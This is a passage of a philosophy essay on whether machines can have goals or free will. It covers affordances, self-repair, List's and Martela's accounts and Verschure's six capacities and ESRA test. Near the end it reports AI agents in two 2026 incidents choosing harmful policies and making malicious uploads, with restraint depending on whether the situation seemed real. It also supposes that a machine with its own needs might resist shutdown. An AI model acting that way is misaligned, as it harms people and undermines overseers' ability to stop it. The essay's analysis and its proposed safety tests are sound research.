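Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make a stronger claim in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. They argue that algorithms cannot match organisms, because organisms find new *affordances*, the things that an object makes possible for a creature with a particular body and particular aims. Kauffman's favourite example is an engine block. Engineers make it to hold cylinders, but someone could also use it as a paperweight, or crack a coconut on one of its corners. These uses have no definite number and no natural order, and nobody could deduce the coconut from the paperweight. The argument is roughly this:

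1. Organisms find new uses for things.
2. No list of possibilities fixed in advance, and no rule for generating one, contains all the uses.
3. An algorithm can use only the possibilities that its list or rule contains.

In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, Jaeger (2024) adds that organisms live in a large world, where most problems are ill-defined, whereas algorithms work in a small world, where somebody has already defined the problem.

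The first premise is true of people and crows, and of populations that evolve. It is less clearly true of a single bacterium, which spends its life switching between swimming straight and changing direction. If agency requires finding new uses, the bacterium, the standard example of a minimal agent, may not qualify. If evolution finds them, the agent would be the lineage, an awkward result that the causal test also gave.

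Whether the second premise is true depends on what counts as a list. Any use that a person can describe fits into a finite text, and a simple program can print every finite text, shortest first, so it will eventually print instructions for cracking a coconut on an engine block. The program cannot pick out the texts that describe uses that work, but people often can't either until they try them. Roli and colleagues could answer that a new use may bring new concepts with it, so nobody could understand the text describing it before they had those concepts. If so, the list would be useless, but it would still be complete.

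The third premise is the weakest, because a machine with fixed instructions can still try things out in a world that nobody has described to it. In *The Evolved Radio*, Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for ways of connecting transistors that would produce an oscillating output. Some circuits oscillated because they picked up radio waves from nearby computers, using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial. The algorithm's rules were fixed, but nobody had a radio in mind as a solution.

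Roli and colleagues could object that the physical world supplied the novelty here, and that the researchers supplied the goal and the measure of success. But the physical world also supplies the novelty when a crow discovers it can bend a wire into a hook. They would be right about the goal, but that is the argument from external goals again, so the stronger claim seems to depend on the weaker one.

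The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. Even if no algorithm can find every use of an engine block, no organism can either. Similarly, a calculator's inability to write out every digit of pi doesn't make people better at it. Showing that organisms outdo algorithms would require an example of a use that an organism found and no algorithm could have found.

### A machine that repairs itself

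If self-maintenance is what matters, an automated factory that repairs itself should settle whether a programmed machine can have goals of its own, but opponents of machine agency would probably disagree about the factory.

The factory would have an intrinsic purpose by Nicholson's criterion, since its activity would maintain it. He could still claim that no machine has an intrinsic purpose only by denying that the factory is a machine, which would make the claim true by definition. The biologist Keith Farnsworth seems ready to accept such a case. In a 2017 article that List quotes, he says the "main impediment" to free will in present robots is that they are not Kantian wholes, meaning things whose parts exist for and by means of each other, as the factory's parts would.

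Jaeger would require more than self-repair. He holds that organisms manufacture themselves, live in a large world, and have no separation between their symbolic and physical sides, while computers isolate software from hardware as far as possible. The factory might run on a program that engineers could copy to any other computer, but it is hard to see why this should affect whose goals the factory has. If the factory stopped replacing its worn chips, it would break down even if its program could run elsewhere. Jaeger's conclusion concerns the present, algorithmic approach to AI, so it leaves room for artificial agents of another kind.

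A factory that repaired itself could be an agent even if the task its engineers built it for was not one of its own goals. If it produced cars for an owner, it would have a stake in replacing its worn machines but none in producing the cars, unless it traded them for the steel it needed for repairs.

### When an explanation needs an agent

The philosopher Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets aside both the origin of goals and self-repair. He attributes free will to a system if it meets three conditions:

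1. It acts towards goals, on the basis of states that work like beliefs and desires.
2. It has alternative possibilities to choose from.
3. Those states are what makes the difference to its actions.

In List's test, a system meets these conditions, and so counts as such an agent, if people have to treat it as one to understand and predict it. This is stricter than Dennett's intentional stance, which requires only that assuming a goal helps.

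Under the third condition, when a committee member raises an arm to vote yes, the intention makes the difference if the arm would have stayed down without it, and would still have gone up with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. The precise state of every neuron is too fine-grained to pass this test, because many other states would also have raised the arm.

List argues that even a deterministic program can meet the second condition, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Only one next action is possible given every bit in the computer's memory, but several are possible given only the system's beliefs and goals. He thinks the level of beliefs and goals is the relevant one for choice, as it is when political scientists explain how people vote. He also thinks a choice can be free even if other people can predict it.

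List also answers the objection that AI systems act only when prompted. Hibernating animals are inactive for long periods too, and one can imagine a drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. He compares AI systems with companies, which economists routinely explain as agents that choose between options. Companies are a good test of the argument that goals set from outside are not a system's own, because founders write down a company's purpose before it does anything. If companies still have goals of their own, then an external origin does not prevent a machine's goals from being its own.

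The weak point is the word "indispensable". List excludes the thermostat and a chess-playing computer because a rule that leads from each state to the next explains them equally well. Such a rule exists for every program, so no program can pass if the rule's existence is enough to exclude it. If people must also be able to use the rule, a strong chess program might pass, because, as with AlphaGo's network, only the goal is simple enough to use. List notes that a rule that mentions the program's objective function may not have got rid of the goal. If the rule has to be usable, a system could also lose its free will without changing, when researchers found a better way to read its workings.

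In 2025, Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, applied List's conditions to AI agents built around language models. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* describes his two examples, Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictitious assassin drone. Martela argues that the only viable way to explain their behaviour is to assume they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this *functional free will*. He does not claim that they are conscious, or that their intentions alter physical chains of cause and effect.

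The drone shows what the definition would allow, but it is hypothetical, so it cannot be evidence about real systems. Voyager is more interesting because it sets its own tasks, such as collecting wood before making a pickaxe. But these tasks all serve an overall aim that its designers wrote into its prompt, which was to discover as many different things as possible. A comparison of goal-based and rule-based explanations, like that of Orseau and colleagues, could test the claim that no other explanation is viable.

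### Verschure's six capacities

Verschure thinks that machines could have free will but that none has it yet. He presents his account in two papers in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*. In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, Verschure (2026) describes free will as a form of control that evolved when animals had to deal with others whose intentions they could not see. He calls this control *Responsible Autonomy* and proposes that it requires six capacities. Science X's *Free will is not an illusion but a control achievement* illustrates them with the example of someone who finds a lost wallet while rushing to work.

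| Capacity | The person with the wallet | Verschure's view of current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Imagines the absent owner's worry | Shallow, because training fixes the representations that the system uses |
| Endogenous drive | Needs to get to work on time | Absent, because people supply the objectives |
| Leeway | Thinks of several things to do, some of them new | Absent, because random sampling from human data does not generate options of the system's own |
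| Normative self-governance | Infers what others expect and resists keeping the money | Absent, because training imposes norms that the system cannot revise |
| Diachronic integrity | Acts as an honest person would over the years | A longer memory imitates it, without lasting commitments |
| Experiential ownership | Recognises the decision as his or her own | Absent, because nothing compares intention, action and outcome with a model of the self |

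He allows that programs which learn games by playing against themselves may come near to active decoupling and have part of diachronic integrity.

The companion paper proposes a mechanism. The agent gathers fragments of its experience, expands them into possible courses of action and selects one. It acts only if that course hangs together, rests on a model that has been reliable, and attracts or repels the agent strongly enough for the amount of conflict it involves. Verschure writes the last requirement as an inequality, which in simplified notation is:

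|net drive| ≥ θ + η · conflict

Net drive is the pull towards an option minus the pull away from it, and θ and η are constants. With θ = 0.3 and η = 0.5, the threshold is 0.3 when there is no conflict, so a net drive of 0.4 towards handing in the wallet is enough. If being late for work raises the conflict to 0.6, the threshold rises to 0.6, and the person goes on considering other options.

Verschure's complaint that people supply an AI system's objectives cannot be the same as the argument from external goals, because he wants to build machines with drives of their own, and engineers would have to install those drives. He thinks present systems lack a need, which is some variable that a system has to keep within limits to persist, and from which its other goals could develop. He says explicitly that his tests do not cover where an agent's norms came from, so an indoctrinated person could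 pass. Like the defenders of the evolution reply, he separates a goal's origin from its present role.

### A test that nobody has run in full

Verschure's test, the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy (ESRA), starts from the hypothesis that a system has neither autonomy nor responsibility. For each capacity, researchers identify the internal mechanism that is supposed to provide it, disturb that mechanism, and check whether the system's internal state and then its behaviour change as predicted. The Brighter Side's *Free will is not an illusion* gives the example of a system that always follows a rule, which might be because a filter blocks every forbidden output or because the system weighs the rule against its other aims. The behaviour is the same either way, so researchers have to find out where the rule enters the decision and what happens when they interfere there.

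Good behaviour without the predicted internal change counts as mimicry. The result is a profile of six readings, each with a lower and an upper limit. Verschure expects addiction, for example, to push drive above its upper limit. He also expects some capacities to fail separately. A psychopath would lack self-governance but own his actions, while a person with an "anarchic hand", which moves against its owner's will, would have self-governance but not own the hand's actions.

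Researchers with access to a system's internals can alter its mechanisms directly. If a company keeps its model closed, researchers can only vary the situations they put the model in. When they cannot read the mechanism, the verdict is "not identified", which is neither a pass nor a failure.

Much of this is still a plan. Nobody has yet built the new architecture to its specification or run any system through the whole of ESRA, and the profiles Verschure gives for a typical human, an AI system with guardrails and various patients are predictions. His older theory of the brain, on which the new one builds, has more than 370 studies behind it, including work with robots, and he reports that a rehabilitation method based on it helped stroke patients more than standard treatment did. He intends to build an AI agent with needs of its own and compare it with one that follows supplied rules. He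 predicts that the rule-following agent will behave as well as the other in simple tasks but fail on drive, leeway and ownership. If it fails on none of the six or on all of them, he accepts that his theory is wrong.

He therefore reached his verdict that no current AI system approaches Responsible Autonomy without a full test. He relied on the audit in the table, which he calls diagnostic and not a benchmark run, and on a partial application of ESRA, from the outside, to two security incidents involving AI agents in mid-2026. He judged those agents deficient in drive, self-governance and ownership, and could not identify the other three capacities. If all six are necessary, one clear failure is enough to support his verdict, but the evidence for these failures is open to doubt.

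As evidence that machines lack drive, Verschure cites agents that faced an unsolvable task and judged their own utility to be "near zero", so that no action could leave them worse off. Yet he also warns that a system's written reasoning is a report shaped for human readers, not the state that produced the action. If such reports are no evidence that a system has agency, they are also poor evidence that it lacks agency.

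On self-governance, he points out that the agents chose harmful policies in 31 to 82% of cases, and that once the situation was unmistakably real, these rates fell to tens of per cent and malicious uploads stopped. He concludes that the agents' restraint depended on how somebody had framed the situation, not on a norm they had worked out themselves. But people with a norm against killing also respond to whether a situation is real, since they shoot opponents in video games but nobody in the street.

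The incidents also do not match Verschure's own prediction very well. An AI system with guardrails should have failed on leeway and left self-governance unidentified, but these agents did the reverse. He writes that the result confirms the starting hypothesis, but failing to reject a hypothesis does not confirm it, especially when there was no known mechanism to disturb. Researchers could look for such a mechanism, as Arghal and colleagues did when they searched a language model's activity for the position of its goal. Verschure's claim that the developers were responsible is better supported, because people had set the agents' goals and the harm required a live channel that the designers did not know was open.

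A machine that did pass might be hard to control. Being switched off would threaten the variables it needs to keep within limits, so Verschure expects it might resist. He proposes a separate set of safety tests, ESRA-S, and a stop mechanism that the deployer builds in and the agent cannot unlearn.

### The thermostat, the chess computer and the maze robot

List denies that the thermostat and the chess computer have free will. He does not discuss the maze robot, but it fails for the same reason, because the rule "keep the wall on the right" explains everything it does. Nicholson's distinction excludes all three because they serve their users and do nothing to maintain themselves.

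Verschure does not discuss thermostats, but he says that purely reactive control does not qualify. His formulas would not exclude one by themselves. He measures how effective an agent is by the share of its deficit that it removes:

efficacy = (deficit before − deficit after) / deficit before

If the deficit is the number of degrees below 20, a thermostat that warms a room from 16 to 19 degrees scores 0.75. A maze robot that finds its charger and goes from 20% to 80% of a full battery also scores 0.75. The scores are the same even though the robot reduced its own deficit and the thermostat reduced its owner's. Verschure would still not count the robot as an agent, because it considers no alternatives and has no norms. Its fixed program wouldn't rule it out, since his own architecture generates its options deterministically and keeps some of its settings fixed for life.
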